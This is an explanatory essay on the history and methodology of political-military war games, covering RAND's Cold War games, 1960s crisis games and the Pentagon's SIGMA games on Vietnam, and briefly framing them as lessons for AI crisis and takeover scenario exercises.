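# What historical political-military gaming teaches about AI crisis and takeover scenario exercises

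## What a political-military game is and how one is run

A political-military game is an exercise in which people play the leaders of states or other organizations in an invented crisis and choose both political and military moves. Governments have run such games regularly since the 1950s to study possible wars, coups and confrontations. Since about 2018, researchers, officials and companies have used the same method to study artificial intelligence. Their scenarios cover races between states to build powerful systems, accidents, loss of control (people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) and AI takeover (AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes). No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can compare a takeover exercise with a real one. Many of the older games, however, rehearsed crises that later happened, and some of their records are now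 public.

The terms are used loosely. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, treats "political-military game", "crisis game" and "seminar game" as names for much the same thing. He had run and played such games since the mid-1950s at RAND, an American nonprofit research corporation. *Beyond the Black Box* (Mobley, 1987), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes a political-military game as a kind of war game that covers the full range of political, military, economic and social questions bearing on a nation's security. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, but conceded that the games in her own archive often don't meet this definition.

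### One game from start to finish

In an invented case, two states face each other across a strait, with a small island republic, Kessa, between them. One state has promised to defend Kessa, and the other claims Kessa's waters. By custom the staff call the first state Blue, the colour for one's own side, and the second Red, for the adversary. Blue's defence ministry is the sponsor, the body that commissions the game and receives its findings. It wants to know whether the promise to Kessa would hold up against pressure short of invasion.

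Six people play each government. Jones wants every team to have at least one person who knows how military forces operate and one who knows diplomacy, and he considers detailed instructions a poor substitute for players who lack this knowledge. He would accept teams of three or four up to about fifteen, but in a team of twenty, some people hardly contribute. A third group, the control team, runs the game (the name has nothing to do with control of AI). Its members also play everyone and everything else, including Kessa's government, the press, the weather and Blue's own intelligence service.

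Play opens with the scenario, a written account of the situation. This one is set eighteen months ahead. Jones recommends between six months and two years, which is long enough for a new problem to develop and short enough for the players' knowledge to still apply. Red's coast guard has seized a ship that was repairing an undersea cable off Kessa, and is holding its crew. Each team also gets a fact book on the forces and other instruments it commands. Jones warns scenario writers against problems with a single reasonable answer, and against selecting reports to lead players to an answer the staff picked beforehand. Lincoln Bloomfield's *Political Gaming* (1959), a lecture the MIT political scientist gave at the US Army War College, also recommends that each team write down its goals, its estimate of the situation and how it expects events to unfold before play starts. Without this record,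 it is hard to say afterwards what surprised anyone.

Then the teams move. A move is a paper with instructions to the agencies a team controls, messages to other governments, and conditional orders. Blue privately asks Red to release the ship, and orders two frigates to escort the next repair vessel, with permission to block but not to fire. In another room, at the same time, Red sends the crew home, keeps the ship and declares an inspection zone around the cable. (In some games the teams take turns. That makes for a sharper exchange and leaves half the players idle.)

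The control team now holds two papers that conflict, and has to decide what happens as a result, a step called adjudication. After arguing, its members rule that a Red cutter and a Blue frigate collide in fog and two sailors drown. They move the game clock forward four days and write a separate account for each team, because the two governments would know different things. Blue reads that the cutter turned across the frigate's bow, and Red reads that the frigate failed to give way. Jones forbids the control team to move a team's forces unless that team has ordered it. He says they should settle uncertain outcomes by plausibility and the purpose of the game, without dice, and that the outcome has to be plausible but need not be the most likely one.

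The control team also adds an inject, a new piece of information introduced during play. In this case, Kessa's president has been talking to Red in secret and will accept the inspections, so the government Blue promised to defend would now prefer that Blue not defend it. The teams then move again. According to Jones, a game usually has three or four such cycles, each taking three to four hours of play and about as long again for the control team. Several days of work therefore cover a few moments in the crisis.

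After play, everyone meets for a debriefing and the teams share their plans. Blue had thought of the escort as its mildest option, but Red had taken the two frigates for the first part of a garrison. Bloomfield reported that practically everyone who had taken part in such games thought the debriefing was perhaps the most valuable part. He advised against relying on one held immediately after play, though, because coming out of a role is a little like waking from a vivid dream.

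Last, someone writes the after-action report, which describes what happened and what the staff concluded. The control team invented the drowned sailors to make a good problem, so a report that concluded from them that escorts lead to deaths would be presenting a game artefact, a result of the game's design rather than of the situation it represents. Red's misreading of the frigates came from the players and is better evidence, though only as good as the likeness between those six people and the real government. Whether a reader can tell these two kinds of result apart depends on the record. Schneider notes that 1960s reports drew on stenographers' verbatim notes, while most later ones are polished summaries, written for the sponsor, that tend to omit embarrassing remarks.

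### Free-form, rule-bound and tabletop

The Kessa game is free-form, meaning it has few fixed rules and the staff judge what each move leads to. In a rule-bound game, tables and formulas determine the results. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966) describes US Naval War College board games of around 1900 that gave a battleship 1,000 points of life, an armoured cruiser 500 and a protected cruiser 170. A torpedo hit cost the battleship 500 points and all its speed. Players of such a game have to express their moves in terms the tables cover, which leaves out events such as a president changing his mind.

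Some early designers tried to put politics into numbers. Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University gave teams units of national resources and had no team represent a real country, so that the results would bear on theory and not on the players' notions of how, say, France behaves. Bloomfield reports that RAND's experimenters gave up numerical values early on because they thought formal scoring oversimplified the world. Shubik and Brewer (1971) say in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that nobody can replicate a free-form game, while players in a rigid one usually cannot explore a branch that the designers left out. Jones points out that running a free-form game several times allows only a rough comparison, because the same players will have learned from the previous round and new players bring different knowledge and a different approach.

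A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based rehearsal, often with one team and no live opponent. A facilitator would read out the seizure, then the collision, and ask each of Blue's ministries what it would do. This format is quick and inexpensive, and it suits questions about who holds which authority. Jones saw two risks in using one team and one move. People who know they will never have to live with a decision may decide differently, and a lone team may come to feel that the staff are manipulating it. Without a live opponent, the exercise also lacks what Bloomfield valued most in gaming, exposure to "the antagonistic will of another". A facilitator's script would have included Red's theory about the frigates only if the scriptwriter had already thought of it.

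People use the labels carelessly, and many events advertised as wargames are tabletop exercises. The difference is whether anyone in the room is trying to beat the team under study.

### From the Reichswehr to the Pentagon

War games with rules go back to 1824, when a Prussian artillery lieutenant, von Reisswitz, introduced one for military use. Games centred on diplomacy came about a century later. In 1929 Erich von Manstein, later a field marshal, organised a game in which German staff officers played through a Polish attack on Germany, with participants acting for governments as well as armies.

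Accounts of this precedent differ. Bloomfield, relying on a secondhand account, dated the German games to the early 1930s and described them as annual events with politicians, businessmen, the arms industry and the propaganda ministry. In the one he knew about, the players had to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. His list of participants cannot describe a 1929 game, since the propaganda ministry was created in 1933. Either the games expanded after Manstein's first one, or the story was exaggerated as it was retold. Politics was not a regular part of German gaming. Vego (2012), who has studied German gaming in the interwar years, finds that the political side of a scenario normally served only as background to set up the military problem.

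American political gaming began at RAND. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) reports that RAND's Social Science Division had worked on the technique for the previous five years. Goldhamer wrote his first paper on a "cold war game" in 1954, and the division had reached its fourth round by 1956. All the players had spent time in the country whose government they represented, and knew many members of its ruling groups. Jones instead credits the economist Thomas Schelling with inventing free-form gaming, also in the mid-1950s. But Jones also says that he and Schelling were dissatisfied both with war games that ignored politics and with earlier political games that ignored military force, so Schelling's contribution looks like combining politics and military force in one game.

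MIT took up the method next. In the autumn of 1958, Bloomfield ran a three-day game at Endicott House in which ten teams of senior scholars and officials dealt with a coup against the communist regime in Poland. He had expected such a scenario to risk escalating quickly into war, but found that it need not if the teams tried faithfully to do what their governments would do. Schelling also ran games with the MIT group, and another game there in 1960 again drew senior specialists from inside and outside government.

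The Pentagon set up its Joint War Games Agency, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 1961. Mobley dates its political-military games from 1962. By 1966, according to McHugh, the usual format was a control team and two or more teams of five or six officials, analysts and other experts, who played in the Pentagon for four to six days and ended with a critique. Each working team discussed its strategies and then conferred with more senior officials, who could spare only a short period each day. This allowed senior officials to take part, but they saw less of the play than the working teams did.

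### Four meanings of anticipation

People who praise a game often say it "anticipated" a crisis. That can mean four different things, and a game may do well on one and badly on the others.

The boldest use of a game is forecasting, which assumes that events will go roughly as the game went. Testing this requires predictions recorded before the event, specific enough to be wrong, and a count of the misses. Bloomfield could point to hits from a 1956 RAND game, in which players had Soviet units withdrawing from Germany and the NATO powers quarrelling over the use of force against Nasser's Egypt. Both soon appeared in the newspapers. He listed no misses, so we can't tell how good the record was, and he called the idea of predicting the future by gaming "the ultimate temerity". Jones's rule for adjudication also counts against forecasting. If the control team can choose one merely plausible outcome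 after another, the resulting path isn't meant to be the most likely one.

A more modest aim is to find possibilities nobody had listed. A possibility need not come true. It counts as a success if the planners' papers didn't include it before the game and people who know the real situation still take it seriously afterwards. Bloomfield's pre-game sheets are useful for this check. For a series of games, Jones adds a stronger test, whether the same surprise recurs with different knowledgeable players. The danger is that the control team may reject the finding. In 1958, MIT students played a revolt by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria before it happened, and the umpires doubted the move was plausible.

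A game can also expose missing plans or powers. In the Kessa game, Blue's players might discover that nobody knows whether the guarantee covers a foreign repair ship. The game has succeeded if the gap is real, which someone can often check in an afternoon by reading the treaty. Games are well suited to finding gaps in law, stocks or authority. Slowness and muddle between departments are much harder to judge because, as Jones says, a small group cannot reproduce the workings of a large organisation. He thought it unwise to test staff procedures with a free-form game.

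Training the participants is the aim that had the most support among early practitioners. Bloomfield thought games had succeeded most clearly at this, and cited the enthusiasm of players and instructors. Enthusiasm is weak evidence, because training succeeds only if people who have played handle a later crisis, or at least a later test, better than similar people who have not. Bloomfield expected experienced officials to learn little from the game as education, while Jones counted the passing of knowledge between specialists among its main products. Training people this way also carries a risk. Mobley calls what players take away "artificial experience", and a player who remembers the fog and the drowned sailors has learned partly from events the control team made up.

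Goldhamer and Speier named three benefits of games: education, identifying problems for research, and testing a strategy before it is used. The third depends on forecasting, because a strategy that fails in a game has failed against those particular Red players and that control team. The result applies outside the game only if they behaved as the real adversary and the real world would.

Judging a particular game then means asking four questions. The first is whether the game was right, in whichever of the four senses its sponsor needed. The second is whether the group examined the alternatives or slid into groupthink, in which a cohesive group drifts towards agreement instead of examining them. The third is whether the players had role fidelity, meaning that their choices matched those the person, state or system they represented would make. Bloomfield worried that "culture-bound Americans"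 playing foreigners would lack it. The fourth is what the institution did with the result afterwards.

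## RAND's Cold War games: how design changed the outcome

In the mid-1950s, a group of mathematicians at RAND and RAND's Social Science Division, where Goldhamer and Speier worked, each built a game called the Cold War Game about the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons in round after round, while players in the social scientists' game never did. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archive and treats the contrast as an early test of how design affects what players are willing to do.

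### The mathematicians' version

Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues hoped for a game that could test strategies for the Cold War. Testing required playing the game repeatedly under fixed rules, so they represented the world in numbers. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country. They could trade, make alliances, take control of countries, pay for strikes or coups through underground organizations, and go to war with or without atomic weapons. Play lasted two weeks, and chips and pegs recorded all of this on a board that everyone could see.

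Helmer wanted expert judgment used in building the model but not during play. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer" that receives stimuli from an artificial environment and returns strategic decisions.

A 1955 rule sheet set the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack. If the attacker had not suffered an attack that year and the target had not suffered one the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Otherwise the losses fell to 30, 15 and 15 per cent. In the heaviest category they were always 60, 40 and 30 per cent. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the largest loss counted.

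Minutes from May 1954 describe a round in which the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, running "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round started in the players' present, covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. The Social Science Division attacked the game as unrealistic, and the only political scientist among the players complained that it left no room for real political action. Helmer replied that the players had used threats, bribes and subversion throughout, and that his group had never aimed for detailed realism.

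### The social scientists' version

The rival design relied on the players' judgment. Teams of specialists played the top executives of the American, Soviet and Western European governments. They gave written moves in secret to referees, who could reject a move as infeasible and could leak all, part or a false version of it to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, riots and the deaths of important people. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do, while the American team could follow any strategy it thought best.

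The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two took a few days each and mostly helped settle the design. A dozen staff spent half their time on the third for four weeks. Thirteen people, including three senior Foreign Service officers from the State Department, worked almost full-time on the fourth for a month.

In one part of the game, the Soviet team modernized its forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy, and the NATO players began to question their whole plan for a war in Europe. French commitments kept shifting, to the despair of the American team. The allies then worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with them, which the staff judged one of the game's most useful products.

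W. P. Davison, who later took the method from RAND to MIT, wrote in 1958 that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

### Why only one group used the bomb

Emery attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' players represented recognizable governments in plausible events and came to feel that their decisions had consequences. He argues that this engaged their moral intuitions and led them to hold back, although the surviving records contain no explicit moral argument. The mathematicians' players saw the dead as a known percentage. Emery grants that self-interest would explain the restraint at least as well as ethics does, but replies that self-interest alone should have restrained both groups.

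That answer works only if bombing was equally unattractive in both games, and it probably wasn't. Under the 1955 table, a player who expected war did better to strike first, because a country that had been hit could hit back only at reduced strength, except in the heaviest category. The 1955 figures may not have applied to the round in the 1954 minutes. The Middle East player's success suggests that a player could also do very well from a nuclear war between others. So the mathematicians' players may have been sensibly following their self-interest as the rules defined it.

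The social scientists' rules, by contrast, discouraged nuclear strikes. The Soviet team had to act as Moscow would, so it would not have opened with hydrogen bombs in 1955, and a referee could have refused the move. The American team had more freedom, but in the play Emery describes, the Soviet team had chosen a peaceful line, which gave the Americans little reason for a nuclear strike.

The games also had different players. Regional specialists and diplomats made up the teams in one, while the other had a single political scientist. Senior officials and experts also mostly avoided nuclear use in later games at MIT, so the choice of players may explain much of the difference in outcomes.

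Davison's testimony is decent evidence that the social scientists' game made people cautious, though he and the other witnesses had helped to build or spread it. It is much weaker evidence that realism was the cause. Nobody left a comparable account of what the players in the mathematicians' game felt. RAND recorded that game in full but no longer has a machine that can play the recordings, and Emery says it is "not certain why" the players crossed the nuclear threshold so easily. The two games differed in too many ways to separate the explanations without putting the same people through both versions or changing one rule at a time. Much later, RAND tried something closer to this with a game whose key variables the staff could change before running it again, described in Niblack and Kanter's *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (1990).

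### Three crises in Europe

RAND's earlier free-form games stayed calm but its later ones did not, so a realistic free-form game is not enough to produce restraint. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games that RAND played for the US Air Force, with procedures that Jones designed. All three concerned a European crisis in the late 1960s, with Blue as the United States and Red as the Soviet Union, and in all three the violence escalated. Three or four people prepared and ran each game, and five to a dozen others played.

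| | North Flank | Central Front | South Flank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Northern Europe, 1966 | Berlin | A quarrel between two smaller states, which Red tried to exploit |
| Play | Two successive afternoons | Five successive mornings | Two weeks, with Blue and Red on alternate mornings |
| Blue's decisions | Five people with a captain in name only | A captain responsible for one decision, usually by vote | A President and Secretary of State, above a Secretary of Defense and Chief of Staff |

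In the North Flank game, the teams had about an hour at a time to agree on a plan. They couldn't agree, and the captains were reluctant to impose a plan. The teams then revealed their plans to each other in a joint seminar, so each side knew the other's thinking when it went away to plan in secret. Discussion also drifted from what a government would decide to do with its forces to how well those forces would perform.

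For the Central Front game, the designers gave the captains real authority, kept the teams apart, and put a member of the control team in each room to write down the arguments, including those that lost. With these changes the teams made decisions, though Blue never reached a consensus on how to escalate. The control team asked for plans covering a period of game time and then moved the clock forward, which led to a new complaint from the players that a real government would have changed its plans as news arrived. The players also had no time to look anything up, and small teams tended to avoid kinds of action they knew little about.

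The South Flank game allowed time for research and let each team respond to what the other had actually done. Splitting Blue into political and military pairs gave it a chain of command, but the political pair couldn't get military facts quickly enough, and the military pair knew about Red only what the control team and their political superiors passed on. Averch and Lavin found this design the most satisfying of the three. In a follow-up paper, *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (1965), they reported that differences in outlook between political and military sections led to actions that did not match the decisions behind them.

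### How missing diplomats sped up escalation

Averch and Lavin thought the level of escalation might be realistic, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe. They had more doubts about the speed of escalation, and attributed much of that speed to the game's lack of diplomatic channels.

Red and Blue could send each other only formal notes or "hot line" messages, and the control team screened every one. Ambassadors could not talk privately with their counterparts, and unofficial agents could not make offers that their governments might later disown. Each team therefore had almost no way to find out what the other side would settle for.

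Each team had to judge the other by its actions. A diplomatic note with no military move behind it tended to look like weakness. Waiting did too, and it often closed off options a team wanted to keep. The teams therefore sent notes and forces together. The firmer the signal, the more the other side read it as willingness to go further, and neither side had the time or the means to check whether that reading was right.

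Each team's rules of thumb then made things worse. Blue began with small increases in force, on the theory that small steps test an opponent at little risk and leave him room to back down. Red matched each step, which didn't require it to understand Blue. After a few exchanges Blue decided that small steps were useless and made large ones, hoping that Red would find the risk impossible to calculate. Red kept matching them and ended up running huge risks, and Blue never learned that Red would have settled for small gains.

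Allies and go-betweens couldn't help, because the control team played all of them while knowing both sides' plans. In the South Flank game, it told Blue that a key country had not replied to a note and told Red that the same country was wavering, and both teams drew conclusions from this. Red was ready to accept Blue's terms, which might have ended the crisis, so the control team changed the country's behaviour to keep the exercise going. The crisis's continuation was therefore an artefact of the game, not evidence that such crises are hard to stop.

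The missing diplomatic channels plausibly affected the outcome, but Averch and Lavin never ran the same crisis with the channels open. Blue's policy might have blocked a settlement even with better channels. Blue refused to negotiate until Red had restored the previous situation, and it would have rejected even a full withdrawal offered as an inducement to talk, because accepting would signal weakness. Blue was also at a local military disadvantage in all three scenarios. Red's players were not experts on the Soviet Union, and Averch and Lavin knew of no real crisis in which Moscow had persisted as Red did. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Moscow might have retaliated by putting pressure on Berlin, but it did not.

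Averch and Lavin also thought the games predicted poorly because no game can reproduce the emotions of a real crisis, although Davison had seen players weighed down by responsibility. In their view, players also know less than officials, especially about foreign governments. Nobody in a game delays or quietly undercuts a decision, as government departments sometimes do even when the decision is a president's, and no designer can supply the surprise of a real crisis.

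The analysts wanted hypotheses from the games. They compared what players did with what governments had done in real crises, asked whether the game design had caused the players' behavior, and proposed to test the remaining hypotheses by other methods. For instance, all three games suggested that leaders would badly need to reinforce a local force within days and would regret not having stored heavy equipment nearby. A participant in early crisis games similarly told the broadcaster WGBH that if a platoon didn't arrive within twenty-four hours, a company would be needed. A planner can check such claims against shipping and airlift schedules without trusting the game. The agreement among the three games is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they shared a designer, some players and a Blue side with weak local forces.

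### Whether crisis games yield knowledge

In the same year, three RAND colleagues argued about this in drafts they circulated by internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007). Robert Levine, whom Averch and Lavin thank as a participant in their games, was sceptical of the method, while Schelling and Jones defended it. Levine thought the dispute was still relevant 27 years later and published all of it as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

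Levine's first worry was that playing through one scenario makes it vivid, so that people come to see a merely plausible story as probable. He also objected that games rely on "ersatz history", invented events that depart a long way from the present, and "ersatz people", players who don't share the characteristics of those they represent. He thought this biased even the hypotheses. Finally, he warned that readers are quite likely to take a result as a confirmed policy conclusion if someone writes it up to sound like one.

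In the extracts that A Horse of Peas quotes, Schelling began his reply by defining a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans. This separation produces misunderstanding, bluff, bargaining and intimidation, which a person working alone or a team working together cannot generate. He compared this to hiding a face in a picture. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to somebody else. In a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes, he added that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

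Jones answered the charge of invented history by writing that a designer could start from today's newspapers, add only tomorrow's equipment, and get a reasonable scenario for three or four years ahead, because quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He claimed only limited confidence in this approach, but more than in any other, and he thought preparing to fight the last war again was worse.

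Schelling makes a strong case that games can reveal possibilities an analyst working alone would miss. Blue players mistook Red's matching moves for boundless determination, an error that a single author who knew both sides' intentions would have found hard to invent. But his argument doesn't answer the objection that the players are only stand-ins for real leaders. A game played by a few RAND analysts shows how they interpret a move, while the sponsor wants to know how the Soviet leadership would. It also doesn't show how often such a mistake would happen. Levine's worry about language had some basis too. Averch and Lavin doubted that such games could support conclusions by themselves, yet they told their Air Force readers that the games "consistently suggested" a need for rapid reinforcement. A hurried reader could easily take that as a finding about war.

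### What a free-form game leaves out

By 1985 Jones had some thirty years of practice behind him, and he was blunt about the limits. Besides the staff work of large organizations, he listed several things that a free-form game represents badly or not at all:

- The time a large organization takes to produce advice, and the incentives that shape the advice. Giving particular agencies their own sub-teams helps to some extent.
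- Individual leaders. He advised scenario writers to treat states as the actors, since players will disagree about what a given person would do.
- The performance of particular equipment or units, such as a Marine battalion. A computer simulation or a detailed war game suits these better.
- The mass of signals, irrelevant messages and noise that reaches a real government. The control team couldn't produce it, and the players couldn't absorb it.
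- A whole crisis from beginning to end, because the participants run out of time.

His verdict was that findings from these games are "suggestive only" and that people with real experience have to test them.

In *Gaming*, a RAND paper on whether games can help with forecasting, Brewer (1974) examined the errors that these same gaps cause. When designers remove slow institutions to keep a game moving, players come away thinking that real institutions will be as easy to manage. When designers speed up the clock, players overestimate how fast anything can change. Designers also like to give both sides matching teams and forces, which can be misleading. In Brewer's example, a Soviet division that leaves Poland only crosses a border, while an American division that leaves West Germany goes home some 4,000 miles away, so equal withdrawals in a game are not equal in Europe. He wrote that people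 also commonly treat a simple game as if it were reality. Designers now have remedies for some of these problems, but Brewer complained that hardly anyone had studied even how much a scenario affects the result.

He suggested going back to old games and comparing the play with what later happened, which would be a fairly cheap way to learn more. This works only if the game was about a crisis that then took place and the record is good enough to show what the players expected.

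## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1962 to 1967: accurate and without effect

The SIGMA games are well suited to the check that Brewer proposed. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran them on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967, shortly before and during a war there, and the Hoover Institution has opened the reports of six of them. In the two best-known games, in April and September 1964, American players bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the communist insurgency in the South. The players acting for North Vietnam responded by stepping up the war in the South. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 with the same aim, and Hanoi kept fighting.

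### The series and its players

Jacob Ganz, who wrote his master's thesis on the SIGMA series, counted ten games in his introduction to the Hoover Institution's 2024 panel discussion *To War or Not to War*. The archive and the players' letters describe four of them best.

| Game | Dates | Players | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA I-64 | 6–9 April 1964 | Lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals and civilian equivalents, with senior officials above them | Bombing the North to save the South |
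| SIGMA II-64 | September 1964 | Service chiefs, deputy secretaries, the national security adviser | The same |
| SIGMA II-65 | 26–30 July 1965 | Lieutenant colonels to major generals and civilian equivalents | Bombing, and whether China would enter the war |
| SIGMA I-66 | 13–22 September 1966 | Senior officials from several agencies | Winding the war down |

The first game, in 1962, was about Laos, though the fighting spread to Vietnam during play. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the Red team's explanation that it meant to win even if that took years, while Blue's goal seemed to be "not to lose". The staff scheduled a second game for 31 October 1963. The presidents of South Vietnam and the United States were both assassinated that November, and the Hoover researchers have not found a report of the game.

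Accounts differ on how senior the players of April 1964 were. Harold Ford, who was there as a CIA officer, calls it a working-level game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. *War Games* (Helms 1964), a letter from the CIA to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that the agency's director, John McCone, expected to join a "Senior Policy Team" on the Blue side. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, also accepted a place, in *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (Bundy 1964). Both descriptions are probably right, because the Pentagon habitually paired working teams with senior officials. The men who later advised on the bombing had therefore seen something of the game, though perhaps not much.

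Each of the three April teams had about fifteen players. Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the insurgents in the South), and Yellow represented China. Red's players included William Sullivan, who chaired the interagency task force on Vietnam, and John McNaughton, a close aide of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. McNaughton seems to have played on Red again in September, when the staff dropped the Chinese team.

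Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, adds that General Earle Wheeler headed the North Vietnamese team, based on the recollections of Robert H. Johnson, a State Department official who had led a study of the bombing plan. Kempster dates the game to late summer but calls Wheeler the Army's chief of staff, a post Wheeler left in July, so the account may mix up the two games.

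It is hard to judge how faithfully the Red team played its role. Its players were Americans, some of whom were making Vietnam policy at the time. Schneider suggested at the panel that they drew on RAND's interviews with about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which described a highly motivated enemy. But Mai Elliott, the historian of RAND's work in Vietnam, dated the Pentagon briefing on those interviews to after the Tonkin Gulf clashes of August 1964, too late to have informed the April game.

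### April 1964: two moves and two bad options

The idea under test came from Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Council. He argued in early 1964 that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, restrain the Viet Cong, because Ho now had "an industrial complex to protect". The administration's version was graduated pressure, in which small, measured attacks would signal that worse was coming unless Hanoi changed its behaviour.

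Robert Johnson's group of intelligence officers had already examined the idea and reported on 19 March that it would not work. They thought Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about the North's factories, and that Hanoi would match American escalation with its own. The Joint Chiefs' game followed less than three weeks later.

The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes two moves with free adjudication. Blue, whose members included some firm believers in airpower, escalated and bombed the North. Red took heavy damage and sent more troops south. At one point the control team had Ho fly to New York in peasant dress and show the United Nations photographs of civilians killed by American bombs, some of them faked.

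By the end, Blue had two options left and liked neither. It could expand the war against the North and risk bringing in China, as had happened in Korea, or de-escalate and lose credibility.

When senior officers discussed the game on its last day, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily charged that someone had rigged it. Ford and another CIA player had the opposite complaint. A week later they wrote to McCone that too many participants had assumed that bombing would weaken the insurgency and make Hanoi call it off, and that the game had seriously underestimated American and foreign opinion. They called the assumptions about bombing "highly dubious", since most of the Viet Cong's strength came from within the South.

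Schneider and Ganz cite the game director's much-quoted judgment that the North could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could "currently deliver by air and commando type raids". That judgment covers only South Vietnam's small forces, so it is little evidence of what American bombers could do.

### September 1964: the principals play

In *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*, Smith proposed holding the second game in mid-September, and McGeorge Bundy agreed to take part. The blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) lists some of the other participants: Wheeler, LeMay, McCone, Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance, and McGeorge's brother William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East.

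In the game, the player acting as president sent a Marine expeditionary force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and American aircraft struck the North on 2 April. According to the scenario for 15 April, observers had watched constantly for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive and had found none. Viet Cong activity had risen immediately, and the Pathet Lao, the communist movement in Laos, had become active again.

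Bombing brought Blue no closer to winning, and the game ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, a CIA player, concluded that even five American divisions would not materially change the situation. He then asked how the United States could win if bombing failed and it would not use nuclear weapons.

### How much the players foresaw

In the most striking match, real Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965, ten days after the fictional ones. The Hoover Institution counts the landing and the start of the bombing among the games' accurate predictions.

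Neither is much of a forecast. The control team set the game's dates, so a match to within ten days is mostly luck. The timing of the bombing came from the players' own plan. Ford reports that a top-level White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had agreed that air attacks would probably have to begin "early in the new year". Players from the same small circle then took part in a game in which the bombing took place in the first half of 1965. The game could test whether their plan worked.

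The boldest claim comes from H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian of the Joint Chiefs' role in Vietnam. In an article that *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* quotes, he writes that play ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 American troops committed. The United States had about that many in Vietnam by the end of 1967, but it is hard to see how the game's moves could have produced that figure. Officials at the time described the April game as covering sixty days, and Ganz says the games usually covered two to four months. If five years and half a million men appear in a report, they probably came from a staff projection. Officials were discussing large numbers outside the games too. In May 1964 McNamara told the president that action against the North meant being ready to commit at least seven divisions.

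The general findings hold up better, especially the one about bombing. *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, the Famous Trials copy of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes the situation in late June 1965. The air campaign was well into its fifth month and Johnson was close to raising the number of troops in the South from 70,000 to over 200,000, but Hanoi had not backed down.

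Red may have been right for the wrong reason, though. In the game, North Vietnam sent troops south in response to the bombing. American analysts later concluded that Hanoi had probably decided in the spring of 1964 to send its own forces, almost a year before the sustained bombing began. Because North Vietnam would have made the same move in either case, the game can't show whether the bombing caused it.

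The players were right that limited escalation would not stay limited. They also worried that China would intervene as it had in Korea. It never did, but the United States didn't invade the North, so nobody learned what would have provoked such an intervention.

The record on public opinion is mixed. The April report warned that the policy would need strong backing from the public and Congress. In August, Congress authorized the president to use force by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 416 to 0 in the House. Johnson also had wide public support for some months after he sent combat troops. The opposition that the staff feared came later. The warnings came from the staff's report and the critics' memo, and in 1966 the control team was still telling the American team that it had underrated opinion at home. The people playing the government did not feel constrained by the public, and this may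 be how they most resembled the real government.

Intelligence analysts already held most of these beliefs. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes their continual doubts that more military pressure alone could win the war. Before the first 1964 game, Robert Johnson's group had warned that bombing would make it harder for the United States to back out. So it is hard to identify any belief about bombing that the games caused.

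The analysts' record was good with one exception, and the games could have helped there. In October 1964, a formal intelligence estimate judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its military attacks in the South for a while. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected more attacks. Players had already gamed the situation twice, and Red had pressed on both times. The games did not persuade the estimators, even though the intelligence community had taken part in them.

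### Who was persuaded

George Ball, the under secretary of state, made the most direct use of a SIGMA result. His *Letter From the Under Secretary of State*, written to Secretary of State Dean Rusk at the end of May 1964, enclosed questions for a strategy conference in Honolulu. One was why the government was considering air action against the North when a recent war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball had already asked colleagues, and was not satisfied when they told him that the game was crudely played and that sixty days was too short. He replied that the game had still revealed serious disadvantages and that nobody had applied those lessons to the plans, and he seems never to have received an answer.

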